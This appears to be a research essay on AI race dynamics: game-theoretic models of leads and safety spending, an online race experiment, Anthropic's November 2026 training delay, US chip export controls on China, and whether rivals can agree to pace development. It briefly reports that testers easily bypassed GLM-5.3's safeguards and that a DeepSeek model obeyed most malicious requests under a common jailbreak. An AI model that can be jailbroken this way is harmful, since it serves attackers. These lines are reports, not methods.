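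More teams usually make the race closer. When the maximum capability is 2, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. In the last row of the table, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, teams that know only their own capability take more risk than teams that know everyone's, an exception to the general pattern on information.

Public test scores give AI companies a rough idea of each other's positions, so the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that publishing them could make a close race more dangerous. However, they note that secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that supports openness instead, because companies in it find it harder to keep a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities. The two results are compatible because companies that make repeated choices can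 hold back for as long as they see their rivals doing the same, while the teams in Armstrong's model have no chance to respond.

### What a distant follower may do

A follower in a patent race may give up if it falls far enough behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a small lead can make a follower drop out if it can see that it is behind, unless it can leapfrog the leader. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder when the race is close. A wide lead would then slow everyone down, which is good for safety.

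AI developers that trail the leader have more reason to keep competing than most firms that are behind in a patent race. They can learn from the leader, rent chips instead of building factories, and hope that a change in methods puts them ahead. Those that keep competing may take bigger risks than the leader.

Suppose a follower has a 10% chance of winning if it develops carefully. Skipping its safety work would raise that to 30%, but half of its wins would then end in disaster. Its chance of winning safely would still rise from 10% to 15%, so even a follower that cares only about winning safely would have reason to skip the work. If a leader with a 60% chance of winning skipped its safety work, its chance might also rise by 20 points, to 80%. But if half of its wins then ended in disaster, its chance of winning safely would fall from 60% to 40%.

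Armstrong's model gives a similar result when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews evidence from contest experiments that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies race theory to states, which may deploy a risky technology too early because they are competing.

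In Armstrong's model, only the first AI can cause a disaster, so a reckless follower does no harm unless it wins. Real followers can do harm without winning. GLM-5.3, for example, came out months after the model it resembled, and testers easily got past its safeguards. A larger lead could therefore make the leader's models safer while giving its followers more reason to skimp on safety.

### What happens when nobody can get ahead

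In Armstrong's model, the danger is greatest when the teams are level, but Gan's model of competing companies includes a case where being level is safest. In that case, every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source.

When companies share their findings, one that does extra research speeds up its rivals as much as itself, so it cannot improve its chance of winning. Each of Gan's three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds, even when findings are private. Sharing means it also gets only a third of the benefit of finishing sooner, because its research is a third of the common effort. It then makes the same choice as an industry that set one speed for everyone.

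| Case in Gan's simulation | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, early arrival helps win the prize | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Private findings, early arrival doesn't help | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| All findings published at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In Armstrong's model, teams that are level can still pull ahead by cutting safety, while in Gan's model they cannot pull ahead at all. The size of the lead matters less in these models than how much a company can gain by going faster. A wide lead reduces that gain, and so does immediate publication.

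Gan lists three ways real releases differ from the ideal case. Companies publish after a delay and keep some research private, so they can still gain by speeding up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out. Today's open-weight releases are even further from the ideal, because a developer can publish a model's weights without explaining how it trained them.

Gan's model covers only loss of control over AI, so the 6% figure doesn't account for attacks by people who use the published findings. Publishing every advance immediately would also take away the months defenders now have to prepare.

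### How people played an experimental race

These models assume that companies calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people actually behave, in an experiment they reported in July 2026. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points each round:

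| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

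Two players who stayed safe for nine rounds would tie and get 59 points each. A player who chose unsafe every time against a safe rival would get about 122 points if no setback occurred. With the risk of a setback included, that player's expected score was about 109 points in the group with a 10% risk and 12 in the group with a 90% risk, so the level of risk should have made a large difference to how people played.

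Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that players would be safer with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum. They found no significant difference. Players who liked risk more in a separate task were also not significantly more likely to choose unsafe development. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often than the other two groups.

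The researchers' finding about leads is exploratory because it came from a later search for other patterns. A rival's last move had the clearest effect. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would switch from safe to unsafe rose by about 80%.

Being ahead had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in an analysis that accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048, barely below the usual cutoff of 0.05). Without accounting for those choices, the reduction was 21% (p = 0.113), which chance could easily explain. Being ahead had no clear effect in a simpler analysis that ignored how lead and previous choices interact.

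The reduction also applied mainly to players who had just played safe. For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the same estimates imply that each step of lead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 19%. The difference between these two kinds of player (p = 0.011) was statistically clearer than the effect of the lead itself. Leaders may have continued with whichever approach, careful or risky, had put them ahead.

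The experiment is weak evidence about AI companies. Participants played a short game for small stakes, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Each choice also depended on what had happened earlier in the game, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of the lead itself.

### What leaders in other industries did with slack

Studies of real companies show how leaders use their freedom, though they measure how fast leaders innovate, not how safe they are. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2005) found that British firms innovated most at intermediate levels of competition. In the paper's model, firms that are level with a rival innovate to escape it. A firm that is one step ahead has plenty of slack, but it stops innovating and collects profits, because if it moved on, the follower would copy the technology it left behind.

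*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. Firms behind the technological leader were more likely than the leader to introduce an improved drive, which fits the idea that leaders put in less effort once they are ahead.

Intel, by contrast, would apparently have innovated slightly faster with a more secure lead. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated that processors would have improved 4.2% faster if AMD, Intel's main rival, had not existed. Without AMD, Intel could have charged more for each improvement, and it would still have needed better chips to persuade people to replace computers they already owned.

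AI companies have to give their existing customers a reason to pay for something better, so they might not slow down when they have a lead. When Samsung was ahead in memory chips, it used its position to prepare for larger wafers years before its competitors. But Samsung didn't have to choose between speed and the risk of a catastrophe, so its behaviour can't show how much of its slack an AI leader would give to safety.

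Companies may even respond to better safety research by going faster. In one of Gan's simulations, safety research becomes 25% more productive, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed. But racing companies raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%. This leaves the chance of catastrophe at 66%, so they lose about a quarter of the improvement.

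### Safety promises that depend on a company's position

AI companies' safety policies take their competitive position into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

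In the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would delay development if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to the behavior Armstrong predicted, in which a company with a lead is more cautious.

Both policies leave the company to judge its own position, which can be difficult. The leading companies' scores on Epoch AI's index were close enough in spring 2026 that their order was uncertain. Under a rule like Anthropic's, several companies at the frontier could each believe that they had no real lead, so none would have to slow down. A rule like OpenAI's could let a company loosen its safeguards when a weaker developer behaves badly, even if the company has a comfortable lead over its closest rival.

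The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a company can hold back a model without a long lead over all its rivals. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in hacking ability in the same month, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival may have been small. A company would find it harder to justify a delay if the danger were less visible than hacking and partners with early access could not help fix it.

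### Anthropic's training delay and its faster development

Amodei argues that a careful leader makes the whole industry safer, which he calls a race to the top. For example, when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for the company in front, but concedes that being in front also speeds up the field.

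Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is competing on capability in order to compete on safety, and that rivals join both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. He also points out, and Amodei accepts, that a company can set an example from second place. If so, taking the lead improves safety only through the extra influence it brings.

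Anthropic took its clearest step to slow down in November 2026, when it was ahead. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions.

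Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). They are to fix vulnerabilities, set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and clean the data and tasks used in training. In Gan's simulations, a pause produces most of its benefit when the leader moves its research computing power to safety, and Anthropic made a similar shift with its staff.

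A six-week training delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller research projects, which are continuing, to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it, so the delay should shorten Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks.

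Anthropic also began an experiment with a waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may have chosen a much shorter period for itself because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals.

The company could afford to wait, having raised $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November, less than two weeks before it announced the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for slowing down.

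The delay came after a year in which Anthropic had sped up. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. Amodei published his first call to slow down on 12 September, during METR's study.

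The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate mainly covers tasks with clear answers. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

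If the central estimate is right, a six-week delay makes little difference overall. Even if all progress stopped for those six weeks, a year at twice the old speed would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old speed. METR finished its study before Anthropic announced the delay, so the study was too early to show whether the company has slowed down since. It does show that a company can lead the field and call for a slower pace while its own development is speeding up.

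One developer's restraint also has a limited effect on the others. When one of Gan's three racing companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three make the same cut. Even a leader that uses its whole lead for safety can't remove the danger from companies that continue capability research.

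However large its lead, a company may not use it for safety if it misses signs of danger in its own work. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that the risks from its automated research were low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated how fast development was accelerating.

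## Policies meant to widen the lead

A leader can also gain time if its government holds the follower back. Anthropic made a detailed case for this in *2028*, its May 2026 policy paper, which aims for an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China. As an argument for safety, it has four steps:

1. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to advanced chips, to the tools for making them, and to the outputs of American models.
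2. Chinese AI falls further behind.
3. American developers and governments gain time.
4. They spend some of that time on safety.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls, and China cannot match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the second, the controls still have gaps or get weaker, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Chinese companies win customers abroad with cheaper products.

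Anthropic's main concern in the paper is authoritarian power, but it also argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. In a US government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

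To slow China down, Anthropic wants more money for enforcement against chip smuggling and an end to Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. The House of Representatives passed a bill on those data centres by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Anthropic also wants a law stating clearly that large-scale copying of models through distillation is illegal, and it wants developers to share information about the culprits with one another and the government. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

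In a July statement, Anthropic denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. It argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do little for security, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The most dangerous model might also be one that China trained in secret for its army. Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

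### What export controls did to Chinese chipmaking

Samsung caught up in memory chips with licensed designs, imported machines and foreign engineers. American export controls are meant to keep Chinese chipmakers from catching up the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States began tightening its chip controls in 2018 and in 2020 barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei without a licence.

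Much broader rules followed in October 2022. American Affairs reports that they covered AI chips and the tools for making 14- to 16-nanometre processors, 18-nanometre DRAM and 128-layer flash memory. American toolmakers had to withdraw their American staff from China's leading foundry (SMIC) and its main makers of DRAM (CXMT) and flash memory (YMTC). The Netherlands also blocked sales to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the block should in principle keep China from making two- and three-nanometre chips.

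SMIC kept advancing, but more slowly than the leaders. It was shipping 7-nanometre chips by 2022 and now uses a third version of that process, called N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Tom's Hardware reports that N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that N+3's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, although they call that comparison incomplete.

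SMIC gets this density from older lithography machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds cost and can introduce defects. If every extra pass ruined 1% of the chips, 30 extra passes would ruin about 26% of them. An analyst at the research firm TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects N+3 to have significant yield problems, based on the chip's structure rather than measured yields.

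TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, about four years before SMIC shipped its first such chips. TSMC moved on to 5 nanometres in 2020, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that SMIC's newest process still falls well short of that generation. SMIC's lag has therefore grown from about four years to more than six. SMIC's finished chips also trail in performance. The main core of the Kirin 9030 Pro does about as much work per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021, and *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a significant gap in power efficiency.

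Huawei hopes to make up some of the difference by stacking chips. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes a target of 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. But Huawei counts every layer in the stack, and by the same method AMD's MI450X would already reach about 460 million.

Output is harder to judge than density. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. But AI processors are much larger than phone chips, so a wafer holds fewer of them and a single defect wastes more silicon. This is consistent with the projection that Huawei's total computing output will remain a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*,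 an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Huawei has since moved its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, though an earlier design does not by itself give Huawei more factory capacity.

SMIC's sales reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of them in China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the fast-growing products included power-management and controller chips, which don't need the most advanced process, so those sales are better evidence that China is replacing foreign chips with domestic ones than that it is catching up technically.

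CXMT has grown much faster. Zhang (2026) reports in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* that its third-quarter revenue rose about sevenfold from a year earlier, to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion). The company credits new capacity, better yields and higher prices during a memory shortage. Its share of the DRAM market nearly doubled over the year, to 9%, so most of the sevenfold rise probably came from growth in the whole market. In September it began mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM. As of September 2025, the United States had not put CXMT on its main trade blacklist, so the company could still buy many American tools. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what strict controls would have done.

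### How China got around the controls

China bought a great deal of chipmaking equipment while the rules were tightening. A congressional investigation found that it received $38 billion worth in a single year, according to MeriTalk. California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry* reports that non-American toolmakers increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies by nearly 50% between 2022 and 2024. SMIC developed its N+3 process using machines it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), testimony for Anthropic to a Senate subcommittee, called the tool controls "working but not well enough" for this reason. A full set of tools can keep producing chips for years, whereas a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power.

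Nvidia also redesigned its chips to stay within the rules. After the United States restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia sold versions in China with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek used one of these, the H800. When the United States restricted those too, Nvidia offered the H20. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in 2025, then approved sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds. China raised security concerns about the chip soon afterwards. The Congressional Research Service thinks this may have been a way to press for better chips.

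Smuggling is hard to measure, but some suspected cases are large. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026) reports that the resignation followed scrutiny of his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

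So the evidence supports the first step better than the second. China's lag in making processors has grown by two years or more since 2022, yet its best AI models still trail by months. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was warning in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through distillation. Export controls may still have kept the AI gap from closing. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that their main constraint is a chip shortage caused by the controls, though nobody can observe how far the laboratories would have got with unlimited chips.

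### When a control makes the follower more independent

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that chip export controls have made limited progress against Chinese AI and have clearly sped up China's drive for self-reliance. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. Both can be right, because the controls may have sped up an effort that had already begun.

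This may happen partly through the learning curve. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia or TSMC has to order from Huawei or SMIC, and each order gives the supplier more production experience. The follower then learns more from its own work, although it learns less from abroad.

That exchange can lengthen the follower's lag but give the leader hardly any more time to pause. The table uses the follower from the opening timeline, which starts six months behind a leader moving at 2 points a month. A control halves the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, and the follower responds by doing more of its own research. The lag then takes a year or more to settle at its new level.

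| Follower's response | Own research (points a month) | Lag once settled (months) | Catch-up time once settled (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| Control, no response | 0.4 | 12.0 | 24.1 |
| Own research rises by half | 0.6 | 10.5 | 18.1 |
| Own research doubles | 0.8 | 9.0 | 13.7 |
| Own research triples | 1.2 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

If the follower doubles its research, its lag grows by three months, which would look like a success for the policy, but the leader can pause for only 1.6 months longer than before. If the follower triples its research, the lag returns to six months and the leader loses more than a third of its catch-up time.

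tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar distinction. They separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. What matters for pacing, they argue, is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. They give priority to distillation because its effect may be large and governments could do something about it.

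Chip controls also directly slow the follower's own research by leaving it fewer chips for experiments. Gan simulates this effect alongside a cut in diffusion. The risk figures are based on the assumptions that the leader pauses and moves its research computing power to safety, and that all danger ends when the first country finishes.

| Restriction on the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest possible pause |
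|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

Halving diffusion helps most here, but it is also a bigger cut than slowing research by a quarter. Gan finds that small, equal cuts to diffusion and research speed work equally well when catch-up time is twice the lag. A 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

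As the follower becomes more independent, cutting diffusion becomes less effective relative to cutting the follower's own research. If the follower is six months behind and gets only 40% of its progress from diffusion, then by Gan's formula a 10% cut in its own research still adds about 0.6 months to the lead, while a 10% cut in diffusion adds less than 0.2. Action against distillation is therefore most useful while China still depends on it, and chip controls matter more afterwards. Gan does not model what either policy would cost or whether a government could achieve cuts of this size.

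### Whether the extra time goes to safety

All the risk figures in Gan's table depend on the leader ceasing to race. If it keeps racing, even removing the follower would lower the simulated chance of catastrophe only from 80% to 75%, because most of the danger comes from the leader's own models.

Export controls impose no duties on the companies they protect. In December 2025, Chhabra asked Congress to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The testimony included voluntary standards for testing and disclosure, but no requirement to slow down or spend more on safety. Anthropic's description of a good 2028 is mostly about wider use of AI, exports, cyber defence and influence over global rules.

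Anthropic's position later changed. In a July statement it asked for mandatory testing, and in September Amodei called for pacing, saying developers "must make wise use of the time we gain". He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work. These measures begin to supply the missing step, but Anthropic's own commitments do not bind its rivals, as a legal waiting period like the one Amodei has proposed would.

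American officials have more often cited the race as a reason to hurry. Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded safety reporting rules for AI in one of his first acts in office, and that his administration's AI plan makes global dominance its main goal. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Anthropic could cite this as evidence that close competition discourages caution, but it is not obvious how large a lead a government seeking dominance would need before it slowed down.

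In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States already has enough room to invest in safety. Parrack puts its advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one and considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, it could match the Chinese laboratory's research with under 30% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

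Chip controls are valuable even if the measured lag never grows, because they protect the computing advantage that lets a leader slow down. Parrack warns, though, that China could erase much of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. Better security at American companies is therefore as much a part of the policy as restrictions on China. The calculation also treats the United States as a single competitor, although its companies compete with one another.

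### Objections to seeking a large lead

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenges seven of Anthropic's assumptions. One is that the next two years will settle the contest. Ding points out that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that electricity took decades to change armies and economies. If AI also takes a decade or more to have such effects, export controls have more time to backfire by helping China build an independent chip industry.

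A reader replied that Ding had not taken seriously the chance that AI will improve itself very rapidly. METR later found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, which strengthens that reply. The finding does not refute Ding's point about adoption, since a company can build a better model long before an army or a factory learns to use it well.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer, citing Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding teams to a race can sometimes reduce the danger. That finding concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and in the same model the leader takes more care as its lead grows. Evidence that real leaders don't always use their lead to invest in safety supports Ding's doubt better.

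Arbel and Tokson, law professors, reject the idea of a race. They see no point at which one country will have won, and they argue that a leader that speeds up often causes its rivals to do the same. For example, OpenAI revealed few details of how its first reasoning model worked, but the model's release proved that the approach could work, and competitors turned to it. The release also shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could compete with fewer chips.

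Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. The West has kept its advantage in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft for decades because both depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. This supports controls on chipmaking tools, but gives little hope of keeping an algorithm secret for long. AI that improves itself could be another exception, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit self-improvement. They also think a follower would catch up once its own systems began improving themselves.

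Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. One country could have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories or wider use of AI in its hospitals. A higher test score matters strategically only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. By this standard, a 12-month lead on a general index could matter a great deal in hacking and very little in drone production.

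A large lead could also provoke the follower by making it feel that it is running out of time to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it believed the United States was close to a lasting advantage. The American lead depends on advanced chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

The winner could also abuse its power. Anthropic fears that an authoritarian government with the strongest AI could gain permanent military superiority and repress its people far more thoroughly. AI could remove the need for human enforcers, who have historically limited such governments. A democratic government, or the few companies that control the technology, would have the same capabilities, and Anthropic's preferred scenario has only a few laboratories at the frontier, all of them American. Anthropic argues that elected governments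 are more likely to use AI well. That protection depends on courts, legislatures and voters keeping control over people with unusually powerful tools, and a longer lead over China does not strengthen those checks.

Arbel and Tokson add that a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Anthropic proposes none of these and describes the competition as continuing. If the lead is temporary, its value for safety depends on what the leader does before it ends.

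Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety would go best from a position of strength. Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, including any plan to use features built into chips to verify an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual one. The threat can work only if the United States is willing to hold back once China agrees, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the largest possible lead.

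## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

A leader can wait longer if its rivals wait too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and ask why companies that would all rather slow down might still fail to do so.

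### When companies can hold back without a contract

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies each choose how fast to improve their models and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than a company's full speed. There is no danger as long as the better model stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own model improves and less as its rival's does.

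To illustrate the game with invented numbers, suppose a racing company gains 1 point of capability a month and safety knowledge gains half a point. Each point of capability raises a company's own profit by 4% and lowers its rival's by 3%. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, each gains an extra half point a month. Each company's extra progress raises its profit by 2% a month and its rival's lowers it by 1.5%, for a net gain of 0.5%. If the risk of disaster is below 0.5% a month, racing is still more profitable, and no promise to hold back will last.

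Suppose one company is in front and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader keeps to the safety limit, it gives up 2% a month in profit growth, but nobody runs any risk until the rival catches up. If the risk above the limit is more than 2% a month, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival won't, so constant racing by both companies is no longer stable.

Between 0.5% and 2%, either racing or pacing can last. If each company expects the other to race, it would only lose its lead by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waited for its rival to catch up and then raced again earned about 1.5% less than one that raced throughout. If each company expects the other to hold back, both do better by pacing.

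This changes if companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model. In the example, a company that secretly races for six months gains three points on its rival. Even after the rival finds out and starts racing, the first company keeps that lead and earns about 9% more than it would if they were level. The last column of the table assumes that companies discount future profits by 2% a month.

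| Monthly risk above the safety limit | What can last if progress is visible | Longest hidden period that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Racing only | None |
| 0.6% | Racing or pacing | 4.5 months |
| 1.0% | Racing or pacing | 24 months |
| 1.5% | Racing or pacing | 59 months |
| 2.5% | Pacing only | Any length |

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it. In the example, a delay that long would make pacing impossible at a risk of 0.6% a month but not at 1%. When progress is hidden, racing can also last at any level of risk, including levels where it couldn't last if progress were visible. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators such as METR, which could report on models before their release.

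Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies lose less by keeping to its pace. If safety knowledge grew by 0.8 points a month instead of 0.5, the two thresholds would fall to 0.2% and 0.8%.

In the pacing outcome, the leader loses its lead. The follower keeps racing until it draws level, and after that both companies advance only as fast as safety research allows. A leader whose model is already far beyond the safety limit won't wait, because the research would take too long to catch up. Companies are therefore more likely to hold back if they start before their models are far ahead of what they know about safety.

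The companies in this game also agree on how large the risk is. If one company thought the risk was 0.3% a month and the other thought it was 1.5%, the first would have reason to race whatever the second did. Real companies may well disagree by that much.

Rivals may also distrust each other. In the earlier game in *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never start again, and it isn't sure that its rival is rational enough to stop. When trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. When trust is medium, they may stop immediately or race to the end. When trust is high, two rational companies will rarely race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse when trust is medium, because if each company can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each may wait for the other to stop first, and then neither stops.

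### What a common rule adds

Voluntary restraint looks much less promising in Gan's model of three companies. If all three followed the common rule that is best for them, development would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Gan compares this with the case where only one company follows the rule and the other two respond as they like.

| Share of computing power for capability research | Risk if one company adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it |
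|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When only one company limits itself, it achieves 27 to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every company. Its rivals may not slow down at all. With three companies, when one slows down slightly, the other two also slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

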